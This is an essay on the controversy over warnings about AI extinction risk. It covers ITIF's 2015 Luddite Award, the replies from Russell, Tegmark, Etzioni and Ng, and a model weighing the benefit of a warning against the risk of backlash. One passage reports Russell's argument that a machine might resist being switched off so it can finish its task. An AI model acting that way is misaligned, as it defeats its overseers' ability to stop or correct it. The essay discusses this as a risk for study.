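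Atkinson wanted governments to double or triple AI research because he expected it to reduce poverty and cure diseases. He said that when experts voiced concern, some policymakers and journalists would seize on the idea of a robot apocalypse, and that the resulting fear could limit government funding for AI and hold back its development. According to ITIF, he also warned of a backlash that would halt progress. He rebuked the other panellists for earlier statements that he thought suggested "we could all die", and accused some of them of Luddism. He would have preferred them to present themselves as responsible scientists who were building safety into AI and were "pretty sure it's going to work".

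The word Luddism made the disagreement sound larger than it was. Nobody on the panel wanted to end AI research, and Atkinson said he supported funding safety measures. According to CIO's *The Terminator question*, Russell said that research should continue but that people should be able to halt it before it got out of hand, and Atkinson then accepted that society should turn down a benefit if the risk was too high. They differed mainly over how frightening a scientist should sound in public.

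The researchers also disagreed with one another. Russell and Soares thought extinction was a serious possibility, Arkin wanted outsiders to have more say, and Veloso disliked the idea of limits. In the published accounts of the discussion, however, only Atkinson predicted that warnings would cost the field money. Of the researchers, Veloso came closest to agreeing with him, but she was talking about restrictions rather than grants.

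### The nomination in December

On 21 December ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, which went to the year's worst case of somebody "stymieing the progress of technological innovation". It listed "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse first, including Musk and Hawking, and people who wanted to ban "killer robots" second, including Hawking again and the linguist Noam Chomsky. ITIF invited the public to choose the winner in an online poll.

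Six of the ten nominees were governments or public officials who had restricted some technology. Several American states, for example, had limited automatic licence-plate readers, and the governor of California had vetoed radio chips in driving licences. The AI alarmists had only talked, but ITIF considered that dangerous enough. In its summary of the nominations, ITIF (2015) said modern Luddites had given up sledgehammers for something more powerful, "bad ideas", which they used to persuade policymakers and the public that innovation caused social problems. *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (Price, 2015) reports that ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies".

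The year before Musk was labeled a Luddite, the award had gone to four states that prevented his car company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to the public.

In the report that accompanied the nominations, Atkinson argued that superintelligence was too far off to worry about. He wrote that machines with full autonomy were "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)", and that this should not be open to debate. He also argued that worrying about superintelligence in public did harm, because doomsday scenarios made it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support more funding. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes his strongest warning, that if the "negative campaign" continued, it could "dry up funding for AI research", except for money spent on controlling AI. He suggested that no legislator would want to be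 known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

This argument that fear would lead to funding cuts explains why a politician would act, since a legislator who voted for AI research might be blamed if it led to a catastrophe. But the argument holds only if legislators fear that blame more than the blame for letting another country move ahead, and if they take seriously a danger that Atkinson himself considered absurd.

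He also argued against a ban on autonomous weapons. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that replacing soldiers with robots would make armies more capable and put fewer of their own people in danger. He thought programmers might be able to make the weapons attack only known enemy combatants, which could reduce civilian deaths.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Russell answered three days later with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), they called ITIF's report "surprisingly polemic" and addressed its claims one by one.

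Russell and Tegmark first objected to the word "Luddite". Thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the two open letters. Gates and Musk were famous for promoting innovation, and Musk's company SpaceX had landed a rocket on the day of the nominations. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, a founder of control theory, had also said that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. If all these people were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning".

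A list of great names does not prove much by itself, because someone who builds rockets may still want to hold back AI. Turing is a more useful example. He wrote that if machines came to think better than people, people should "feel greatly humbled", and that the prospect could cause anxiety, but he did not try to stop anyone from building computers. If naming a danger were enough to make someone a Luddite, Turing would be one. But ITIF's own definition requires a Luddite to want to hold the technology back, so the charge depends on what the people behind the January letter wanted.

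Russell and Tegmark said they wanted AI research to continue, and that keeping AI beneficial was the way to guarantee this. As evidence, they cited $10 million from Musk for safety research and $15 million from the Leverhulme foundation. In response to Atkinson's fear, they argued that leaving the safety questions unanswered could itself slow AI research, because a limited failure like the "Flash Crash", a sudden stock-market plunge in 2010, could damage public confidence.

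The January letter supports them, since it called for more research, not a slowdown. However, Russell had told the panel in June that people should be able to halt the research if it was heading towards a bad outcome. An organisation that wants AI to advance as fast as possible could reasonably dislike that condition, although Atkinson had agreed to something very similar at the same event. The weapons letter did call for a ban. Its signatories were trying to hold back one technology, so ITIF's definition fits them much better. Russell and Tegmark compared them to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Both sciences had flourished afterwards, and President Nixon had maintained that giving up biological weapons would not weaken American security.

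They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide possible risks to humanity to protect their funding. That was somewhat unfair, because he had asked for safety work as well as a reassuring way of describing it. But scientists could not have followed his advice honestly unless they were "pretty sure it's going to work".

On timing, Russell and Tegmark objected less to Atkinson's estimate than to his statement that it should not be debatable. In surveys, AI researchers gave widely varying estimates of when superhuman AI would arrive, from fairly soon to never. Russell and Tegmark added that a distant date would not make safety research premature, because the hardest questions might take decades to answer. Atkinson had not estimated how long the safety work would take, so his "century" could not show that it was too early to start.

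They then denied that funding was in danger. Investment in AI had reached record levels in the two years since the debate about its risks became heated. Earlier in December, Musk and others had announced OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, with commitments of $1 billion. Russell and Tegmark called this arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history, and pointed out that one of ITIF's alleged Luddites was paying for a large share of it. The Kurzweil Library and Gizmodo also noticed that ITIF had left OpenAI out.

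OpenAI was an embarrassing example for Atkinson, because Musk's fear of AI had led him to put money into building it. But it did not fully rebut him, because on the panel he had spoken of government funding, while OpenAI's money was private and so far mostly promised. He was also making a prediction, which two good years could not refute. The record of funding over the following decade is much better evidence than either side had in 2015.

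### The award and the report on "myths"

On 19 January 2016 the alarmists won the award with 27 percent of the vote. That was a clear lead among ten candidates, but an open online poll run by a think tank is weak evidence of what the public believed.

In announcing the award, Atkinson conceded part of what Russell and Tegmark had argued. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," he said of Musk and Hawking, whom he called pioneers of science and technology. He also said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research on its safety. He now accused them of giving "aid and comfort" to a Luddite impulse in society by demonising AI.

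The prediction about money had also changed a little. In December Atkinson had warned that funding could dry up. In January ITIF said that panic could hold back AI by discouraging "more robust public and private investment". This version includes private investment, so OpenAI's billion dollars counts against it more directly. But it is also harder to test, because investment can rise and still be lower than it would have been without the warnings. If AI funding grew by 20 percent in a year when it would otherwise have grown by 30 percent, Atkinson would have been right, but the totals would not have shown it.

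ITIF returned to the subject that June with *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, in which Atkinson (2016) tried to refute the beliefs that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and perhaps exterminate humanity. He blamed these beliefs on critics moved by "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance" and on media seeking clicks. Extinction was now one of several worries he addressed, and he stressed the danger that policymakers would try to slow AI's progress.

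Atkinson called the extinction scenario science fiction and wrote that people would be lucky if machines became "smart enough to make us a sandwich". His technical reasons were that silicon chips were no longer improving so quickly and that progress in AI outside deep learning was relatively modest. The second reason now looks weak, since most of the later progress came from deep learning. He thought it unlikely that people could build machines with human-level intelligence, but argued that any such machines would remain under control because nobody would build them unless they were largely safe.

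Russell's example of King Midas bears on that last claim. A company can refuse to build a machine it knows to be unsafe, but Russell was worried about designers who believe they have given the right instructions and discover too late that they have not. Atkinson's confidence makes more sense if mistakes show up early and people can correct them. His "innovation principle", which held that governments should treat AI as fundamentally good and deal with risks "if and when they arise", rested on the same assumption. That rule is sensible for a faulty household appliance, but Russell had told the panel that AI might resemble climate change, where the damage becomes irreversible past a certain point. The rule would come into effect too late for a danger of that sort.

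Despite its tone, the report ended with a recommendation that Russell and Tegmark could have supported. Atkinson asked governments to significantly increase support for AI research, including research to make AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". He had already backed safety work on the panel. His position was more mixed than the award suggested, because he wanted the state to fund safety research but wanted the people who thought it most urgent to stop making their case in such alarming terms.

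Two well-known AI researchers, Rodney Brooks and Roger Schank, gave Atkinson comments on the report. Brooks thought that people grossly overestimated what machines could do, and Schank had taken part in the "Dark Ages" panel of 1984. Their help shows that ITIF's view of AI's abilities had some support within the field, but not that either of them expected the warnings to lead to cuts.

### Weavers and nuclear engineers

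At least one prominent AI researcher made a comparison like ITIF's. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that every new technology had frightened people, from the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to those who now feared killer robots. When people did not know how a technology would affect their livelihoods and sense of self, he wrote, "our fearful minds fill in the details".

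Etzioni had also answered Musk and Hawking in December 2014, in an essay excerpted in UW CSE's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that they confused intelligence with autonomy, and compared saying that AI would start pursuing its own purposes to saying that a calculator would start making its own calculations. He added that software could not yet pass a fourth-grade science test, which today's chatbots do easily. He ended by warning that if "unjustified fears" led people to constrain AI, humanity could lose advances that would save lives.

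Etzioni's warning is closer to Atkinson's position than anything the researchers on the June panel said. But Etzioni was worried about constraints and lost benefits, and did not mention grants or an AI winter. His warning also applies only if the fears are unjustified, so it depends on his argument about autonomy.

In 2019, Russell replied to the weavers comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*. He called the comparison a classic *ad hominem* argument, one that attacks the speaker instead of the claim, and found it weak even as an attack on the speakers. He argued that Hawking understood scientific reasoning, that Musk had supervised and invested in AI projects, and that nobody could call Turing, Wiener, I. J. Good or Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, too ignorant to discuss the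 subject. He wrote that calling such people Luddites was like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that a fission reaction needs controlling.

A nuclear engineer who warns about a reactor's dangers is not against nuclear power, and usually wants the reactor to run. Russell made the same point in answer to Etzioni, who had complained that gloomy predictions ignore the benefits of AI, and to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell argued that if AI offered no benefits, nobody would be trying to build it and there would be no danger to discuss, and that if people failed to control the danger, they would not get the benefits.

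The comparison with nuclear engineering is a good reply to the charge of Luddism but weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Engineers know how a fission reaction gets out of control and can calculate when it will, but in 2015 nobody had a superintelligence to examine, and Etzioni denied that a program would develop purposes of its own at all. Russell's reply to that was the one he had given Atkinson on the panel, that a machine does not need its own purposes to resist being switched off, because it cannot complete the task people gave it if it is off. He also suspected his colleagues of tribalism in defending their field against what they took to be an attack, though this was a guess about their motives, as was Etzioni's remark about fearful minds.

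### Objections to the award

Some critics objected to the prize itself. Perelman (2016), in *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the Association for Computing Machinery's Ubiquity blog, compared it to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out every month from 1975 to 1988 to shame people for wasting public money. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research. Perelman cited Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, who believed that the fear of public humiliation had made researchers less willing to take risks. The organisation that gave the Luddite prize wanted more innovation, but it had adopted a method with a reputation for discouraging it.

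Perelman agreed with ITIF that many alarms about technology were exaggerated or bogus, and gave fears of vaccination as an example. But he thought the honest response was to show where an alarm was mistaken, and that calling people Luddites was a way to cut the debate short. He also wondered whether ITIF was trying to please the technology companies that, he said, provided most of its funding. Besides using the label, ITIF had briefly given reasons for thinking the alarm mistaken, mainly a date that Atkinson declared to be beyond debate.

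The label was also unfair to the original Luddites. Looking back at the nominations, Fortune (2023) explained that the Luddites were skilled users of the textile technology of their time who opposed the wealthy industrialists taking away their way of life. Perelman likewise noted that the machines they broke really did threaten their jobs. Hawking and Musk had no such grievance against AI. ITIF's nominees the year before had included "the media and pundits" who claimed that robots were killing jobs, and they had much more in common with the original Luddites.

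## Was the worry about whether the warnings were true, or about what they would do?

Atkinson told the public that superintelligence was about a century away and that frightening talk about it could cut off research funding. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. Even a true warning can do great harm, as when a shout of "fire" in a burning theatre starts a crush at the exits, and a false warning does no harm if everybody ignores it.

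Critics of the risk warnings made three different claims, often without separating them:

- The warnings are false. Advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe, or not for such a long time that nobody needs to think about it yet.
- The warnings do harm even if they are true.
- The warnings do harm because they are false. People give up something valuable to avoid a danger that does not exist.

If someone proved that advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, people who had called the warnings false would be wrong. So would people who had called them harmful because they were false, since avoiding the catastrophe might be worth losing a few years of research. Only people who had called the warnings harmful even if true could keep their objection, and they would have to explain why the harm outweighed the benefit of knowing.

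Only one of the two arguments about AI winters, the one from hype, assumes that the warnings are false, or at least far too early. The other is that a frightened parliament could cut grants, which it could do whether or not its fears were justified. If they were justified, cutting some of the grants might be the right thing to do.

### What the critics claimed

Atkinson (2016), in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths*, mostly argued that the warnings did harm because they were false. He saw "a real risk that policymakers will seek to retard" AI's progress, and thought this would be a terrible outcome because AI systems were "no different than shovels or tractors". If AI might exterminate people, though, a delay could be a sensible precaution, so the harm he described depends on his view that AI is an ordinary tool.

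Etzioni's 2014 warning about "unjustified fears", which UW CSE quoted, was of the same kind. He took a different line in an October 2016 interview for Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. When the interviewer asked why respected scientists warned about AI, he answered that they always added "eventually" or "could", and that with this qualifier he agreed with them. He said "absolutely it's possible" that AI might spell doom for humanity over a thousand years or more, but he did not want the long-term discussion to distract people from jobs and weapons. This objection could hold even if the warnings were true, since a true warning can distract people as easily as a false one, but it depends on the danger being distant. Etzioni thought existential risks were decades or centuries away, and if he had expected them within ten years, he would presumably have counted them among the issues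 that deserved attention.

Etzioni's evidence about timing came from a survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, about two thirds said it would take more than 25, and a quarter said never. Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years". They pointed to a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the leading researchers who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic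 for humanity. Etzioni agreed in his response that scientists should assess statements about AI risk on data, and so agreed, in effect, that the argument had to be about whether the warnings were true.

Ng's comparison with Mars was mainly about timing, though it sounds like a claim that the warnings are false. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that when Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, he allowed that robots might one day be intelligent.

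An interviewer once asked Ng whether politicians or the public could become hostile to AI research because they saw it as a threat to their livelihoods. Bailey's *AI disruption and jobs* quotes his answer. Ng called evil killer robots "a PR distraction from the real issue", which was the loss of jobs, and said researchers had a responsibility to be honest about it. So he objected to alarming people about a danger he didn't believe in, but was willing to alarm them about one he did, even when the question was how to avoid hostility to his own field. His 2023 letter also addressed whether the warnings were true before turning to their effects. He found the arguments for extinction vague, then listed the damage they did.

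LeCun is harder to classify because he objected on both grounds. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. That October, in a post that DailyAI reproduces, he wrote that "Geoff, and Yoshua" (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio) were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. The Decoder reports that he thought the real disaster would be a few corporations taking control of AI. That could happen, and would be bad, even if the warnings were true. But whether it would be worse than letting anyone download the most powerful models depends on how dangerous those models are, which is what the warnings were about. LeCun seems to have kept linking the two points. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, transcribed a speech LeCun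 gave at the United Nations' open-source week and took him to mean that fears about AI were overblown and that the resulting regulation threatened open-source alternatives.

Some institutions argued similarly. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field about every five years, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. The report's seventeen authors included Etzioni and Rodney Brooks. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, list among its main messages that "misunderstandings" about AI could fuel opposition to useful technologies, and that "poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake". Few people would defend poorly informed regulation, and the disagreement is over who is poorly informed. *Artificial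 Intelligence and Life in 2030* also argued that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow the technology or drive it underground, and so hinder the work of making it safe. One can accept this argument without thinking the fears baseless.

An argument that the warnings do harm because they are false can also go out of date. In September 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, described AI as an incremental development that many people mistook for a revolution. As evidence, it said that scientists, not autonomous machines, deserved credit for the discoveries people attributed to AI. This was reasonable then, but AI systems have since made important discoveries with little human help, so the argument now needs different evidence.

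The clearest statements that warnings do harm even if true came from people who had no wish to protect AI research. Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it drew public attention away from the ways AI was already violating human rights. He answered that nobody tells campaigners to keep quiet about climate change for the sake of campaigns against child labour. He would understand the request, he added, if it came with a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. For him, even this objection depended on whether the warnings were true. But the people who asked him did not need to show that catastrophe was impossible. If attention is scarce, it might be reasonable to put certain harms ahead of a small enough chance of catastrophe, and the argument would then be about how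 small that chance is.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey (2023)* treats "Do not even talk about superintelligence" as a separate type of argument. The reasons given for it include fear-mongering, slow adoption of AI, and another cycle of hype and disillusionment. Of these, only slow adoption could result just as well from a true warning as from a false one.

### The appeal to consequences

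Nobody in the dispute argued that AI must be safe because their grants would otherwise be at risk. That argument would be an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of treating a claim as false because believing it would have bad effects. A government's reaction to a warning about superintelligence is not evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

People can make a milder version of this mistake without noticing. A researcher who dreads the effects of a warning may search it hard for flaws and accept the first reassuring argument. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) writes that experts on danger will often say unwelcome things, and that anyone who starts to despise the messenger for it should take that as a bad sign. His example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster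 rockets, argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in freezing weather. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the seven people on board died. A delay would have been expensive, but that had no bearing on whether the seals would hold.

The example is a little too convenient, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the many that did not. An engineer who objected to every launch would have been wrong most of the time. That record, rather than the consequences of a delay, would have given NASA a good reason to stop listening.

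The harm that a mistake would cause should affect how much evidence people demand before they act. Price takes his examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A hospital emergency department treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack could be fatal, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Neither practice is a mistake about the facts. Price concludes that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which people should take a risk seriously. For a danger to the whole species, he suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident in ten million flights.

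Price applied this principle to the scientific journal *Nature*, which had published an editorial in 2023 urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. He thought so large a risk should be dismissed only with great certainty, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be that certain. His principle is a good answer to somebody who says only that catastrophe is unlikely. It is a less complete answer to Atkinson, who said that taking the warnings seriously would slow growth and medical progress, because a decision also has to weigh the harm done by acting on a false alarm.

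Effects are also a good reason for choosing when, how and to whom to speak, though a choice about presentation can also affect accuracy. Soares was thinking about effects when he regretted the pictures of the Terminator. Russell presumably was too when he wrote *Human Compatible*, which starts with familiar problems such as biased algorithms before it comes to superintelligence. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of January 2020, the reviewer admired how normal this made the subject sound but was uneasy about the method. The reviewer thought Russell understood that the evidence for several of the present-day problems was weak, and that a careful reader would notice this while a careless one would come away frightened.

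### When would silence be right?

An invented example shows how the question of effects depends on the question of truth. A researcher suspects that AI may be dangerous and must decide whether to say so in public. Let *p* be the chance that the risk is real, *r* the share of the harm that an early warning would avert, and *H* the size of the harm. Let *q* be the chance that the warning causes a backlash, and *C* the cost of that backlash. On average, speaking does more good than harm if

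*p × r × H > q × C*

The following figures are made up for illustration. Suppose the harm being warned about is 1,000 units, a warning would avert 2 percent of it (*r* = 0.02), and the warning has a 30 percent chance (*q* = 0.3) of causing a backlash that does 2 units of harm. The expected harm from speaking is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The expected benefit is *p* × 0.02 × 1,000, or 20*p*, where *p* is the researcher's estimate of the risk. The two are equal when *p* is 0.6 ÷ 20, or 3 percent, so a researcher should speak if they put the risk above that and keep quiet if they put it below. At 5 percent the expected benefit is 1.0, and at 2 percent it is 0.4.

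These two researchers disagree only about the size of the risk, but they reach opposite conclusions. Neither can settle the matter by citing the backlash alone. To recommend silence at every value of *p*, a critic would have to show that the expected harm from the backlash exceeded 20, the benefit of speaking when the danger is certain. If the chance of backlash is 30 percent, a backlash would have to do about 67 units of harm instead of 2.

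The other figures matter too, as some variations show:

| Change to the example | Risk at which speaking becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No change | 3% |
| The warning averts a tenth as much harm (*r* = 0.002) | 30% |
| The backlash costs ten times as much (*C* = 20) | 30% |
| The researcher warns specialists instead of the press, and a backlash is less likely (*q* = 0.1) | 1% |

Ng's remark about Mars is best read as a claim about *r*. If nobody can do anything useful about evil AI yet, an early warning prevents almost no harm and isn't worth even a modest backlash. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to begin work. Atkinson was mainly concerned with *q* and *C*. He might have been right about both and still wrong to recommend reassurance, if the risk was large enough.

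The last row of the table is based on the assumption that a private warning prevents as much harm as a public one. In that case, a researcher who puts the risk at 2 percent should tell colleagues but not journalists. Researchers can therefore properly choose how to give a warning based on its effects.

Nobody knows *p*. Bengio suggests averaging over the opinions of experts in Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*|his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

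The benefit in the formula rises in proportion to *p*, so the researcher should use the average of the experts' estimates rather than the typical one. If nine experts put the risk at 1 percent and a tenth puts it at 30 percent, the average is 3.9 percent. By the figures above, the researcher should then speak, even though nine of the ten would advise against it. This gives the tenth expert a great deal of influence, which is reasonable only if that expert knows as much as the others.

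A large enough *H* also makes almost any warning worthwhile. If the harm is a million units instead of 1,000, a risk of 0.003 percent is enough to justify speaking. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio replied in 2024 that the chances were not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a recent survey had put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. He added that nobody had to treat the losses as infinite.

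The formula leaves out honesty, though many scientists would say that they owe the public their real opinion even if giving it harms the field. It also leaves out trust. If the public learnt that researchers had kept quiet to protect their grants, it would have less reason to believe them later, even when they had good news. The formula also uses the same *C* whether or not the risk is real, although restrictions on research that would be a loss if AI is harmless could be a gain if it is dangerous. Finally, a backlash would fall mainly on researchers and a catastrophe on everybody, so researchers who considered only their own interests would keep quiet too often.

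### Were the sceptics protecting their field?

If the case for silence depends on how real the risk is, it matters whether the people who said it wasn't real had judged it fairly or were swayed by other motives.

Russell thought some of them had not. His main example was a sentence near the beginning of the Stanford report, reprinted in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016): "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell believed this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected the main reason for it was "tribalism". He found it odd to defend the field by saying that AI would never succeed.

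Russell read the sentence rather strictly. It contains the word "probably", and superhuman AI need not take the form of a race of robots like those in films. There are also explanations other than tribalism. The panel was asked to describe life in a North American city up to 2030, and Grosz and Stone explain that its members drafted their sections in a single day of intensive writing. The members also deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. But haste cannot be the whole explanation, because two years later Grosz and Stone still described a general-purpose AI as science fiction. They seem to have believed it, but that does not rule out tribalism, since people can sincerely believe what suits their group.

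In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, distinguished scepticism that aims to understand a subject from scepticism that people voice in public to achieve something else. The best-known example of the second is the tobacco industry's campaign, from the 1950s onwards, to avoid regulation by making the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Baum thought that AI companies might one day do the same about superintelligence. He also described a less familiar kind of political scepticism, in which academics play down superintelligence to protect the reputation and funding of AI as a whole. He traced it to the AI winters, which had left many researchers afraid that grand predictions would fail again and bring on another winter.

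This is close to the fear Atkinson expressed in 2015, but Baum found only hints of it. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most were not attacking their opponents. One exception was Etzioni, who apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Baum also thought the motive had weakened by 2018, because the boom rested on real achievements and AI researchers had no trouble finding work. He expected it to be stronger among people old enough to remember an earlier bust. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

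Baum did see a structural problem in that the people who know most about AI also build it, and they and their employers have an interest in avoiding restrictions. Climate scientists, by contrast, do not usually work for oil companies. Baum compared the situation in AI to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, wrote in *New Scientist* in 2023 that he had once assumed his colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, he had decided that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". In *Facing AI extinction*, he explains that after several cycles of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant,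 though in his experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

Bengio gave a more personal account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, in August 2023. He had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and followed the argument, but he carried on with his work, "looking the other way". He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also thought self-image had played a part, because people want to believe their work does good and find it painful to consider that it might do enormous harm. ChatGPT changed his mind within a couple of months, and he cut his estimate to between five and twenty years, with 90 percent confidence.

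Bengio's account supports the idea that researchers had motives for doubting the risk, but not the motive that Baum described. He describes a comfortable belief about his own work and an ordinary judgment that the technology was far off. Most of his colleagues shared that judgment, and it turned out to be badly wrong. He does not mention grants, legislators or the fear of another winter. His memory may also be unreliable, because someone who has changed sides may find it easier to explain the old opinion by psychology than by the reasons that once seemed good. Nor is his account fully independent of Krueger's, since he thanks Krueger at the end of his post.

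People who warn about AI have incentives too. In a post quoted by Futurism, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would favour their own companies. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) collects several such charges. The investor Marc Andreessen divided pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", while the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres linked technological optimism to an authoritarian ideology. Hinton instead put the difference between optimists and pessimists down to temperament, and said he was "mildly depressed" himself. Baum had anticipated that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

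None of these motives shows that anyone is wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's organisation, made this point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), after the critic Maciej Cegłowski had tried to explain the worry through the psychology of the people who held it. The response observes that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. To win such bets, people had to study the engineering. MIRI was defending people who warned about AI, but the same reply applies to Russell's charge of tribalism against LeCun and the Stanford panel.

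Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for a claim. The Stanford panel offered no argument against superhuman robots, so readers who believed its claim were relying on the judgment of seventeen authors and had reason to ask what might have influenced it. The same is true of the public statement on extinction that Hinton and many other experts signed in May 2023, which was one sentence and a list of names. But anyone can examine Bostrom's argument about goals and Etzioni's about autonomy without knowing who stood to gain from them.

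## Is a field safer if it talks about its dangers or keeps quiet?

Atkinson wanted AI researchers to reassure the public so that legislators would keep paying for their work. Stuart Russell thought this advice would hurt the field it was meant to protect. In his view, people turn against a technology because of accidents, and engineers prevent accidents by talking openly about what could go wrong. His main example was nuclear power, but Andrew Ng later used the same example to argue that frightening talk had held back a technology that would have saved lives.

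### Two readings of nuclear power

In his 2019 article, Russell blamed the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) for cutting short the growth of nuclear power. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to do so. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had immediately before Chernobyl.

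Russell was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would eliminate the serious risks of AI, so calling attention to them was inappropriate. Russell replied that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, and that nobody does this work if everyone assumes others are doing it.

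Russell had made a shorter version of the argument with Allan Dafoe in 2016, when they answered Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions ignored AI's benefits. They wrote that by this reasoning, nobody should mention a possible nuclear meltdown, or work on preventing one, because nuclear power might one day be very cheap. They thought Chernobyl had shown that it was unwise to claim a powerful technology carried no risks. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story is a reason not to call superintelligence impossible, but it has no bearing on whether warnings protect a field.

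In March 2026, Ng compared AI with nuclear energy in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in The Batch that was mostly about public opinion of AI. He wrote that oil companies had worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy, and that exaggerated safety worries then stifled the industry. By his account, the fuels that took its place caused millions of premature deaths through air pollution and a massive increase in carbon dioxide emissions. He did not want exaggerated worries about AI to have a similar result.

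Russell and Ng agree that nuclear power grew much less than it might have, and that fear was one reason. But Russell thinks the fear came from real disasters, while Ng thinks interested parties manufactured much of it. Both could be partly right.

### What stopped the reactors?

The dates seem to support Russell. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, new reactors averaged about 20 a year in the 15 years before Chernobyl and four a year five years after it. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* reports that the world had 420 operating reactors in 1989 and only 443 thirty years later.

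But a reactor takes years to build, so the number that open in a given year depends on decisions made years earlier. Builders started work on 44 reactors in 1976, more than in any other year, according to a report from BMK, Austria's climate ministry. That was three years before Three Mile Island and ten years before Chernobyl. Some of the fall in Russell's figure was therefore the result of decisions made before the Chernobyl accident.

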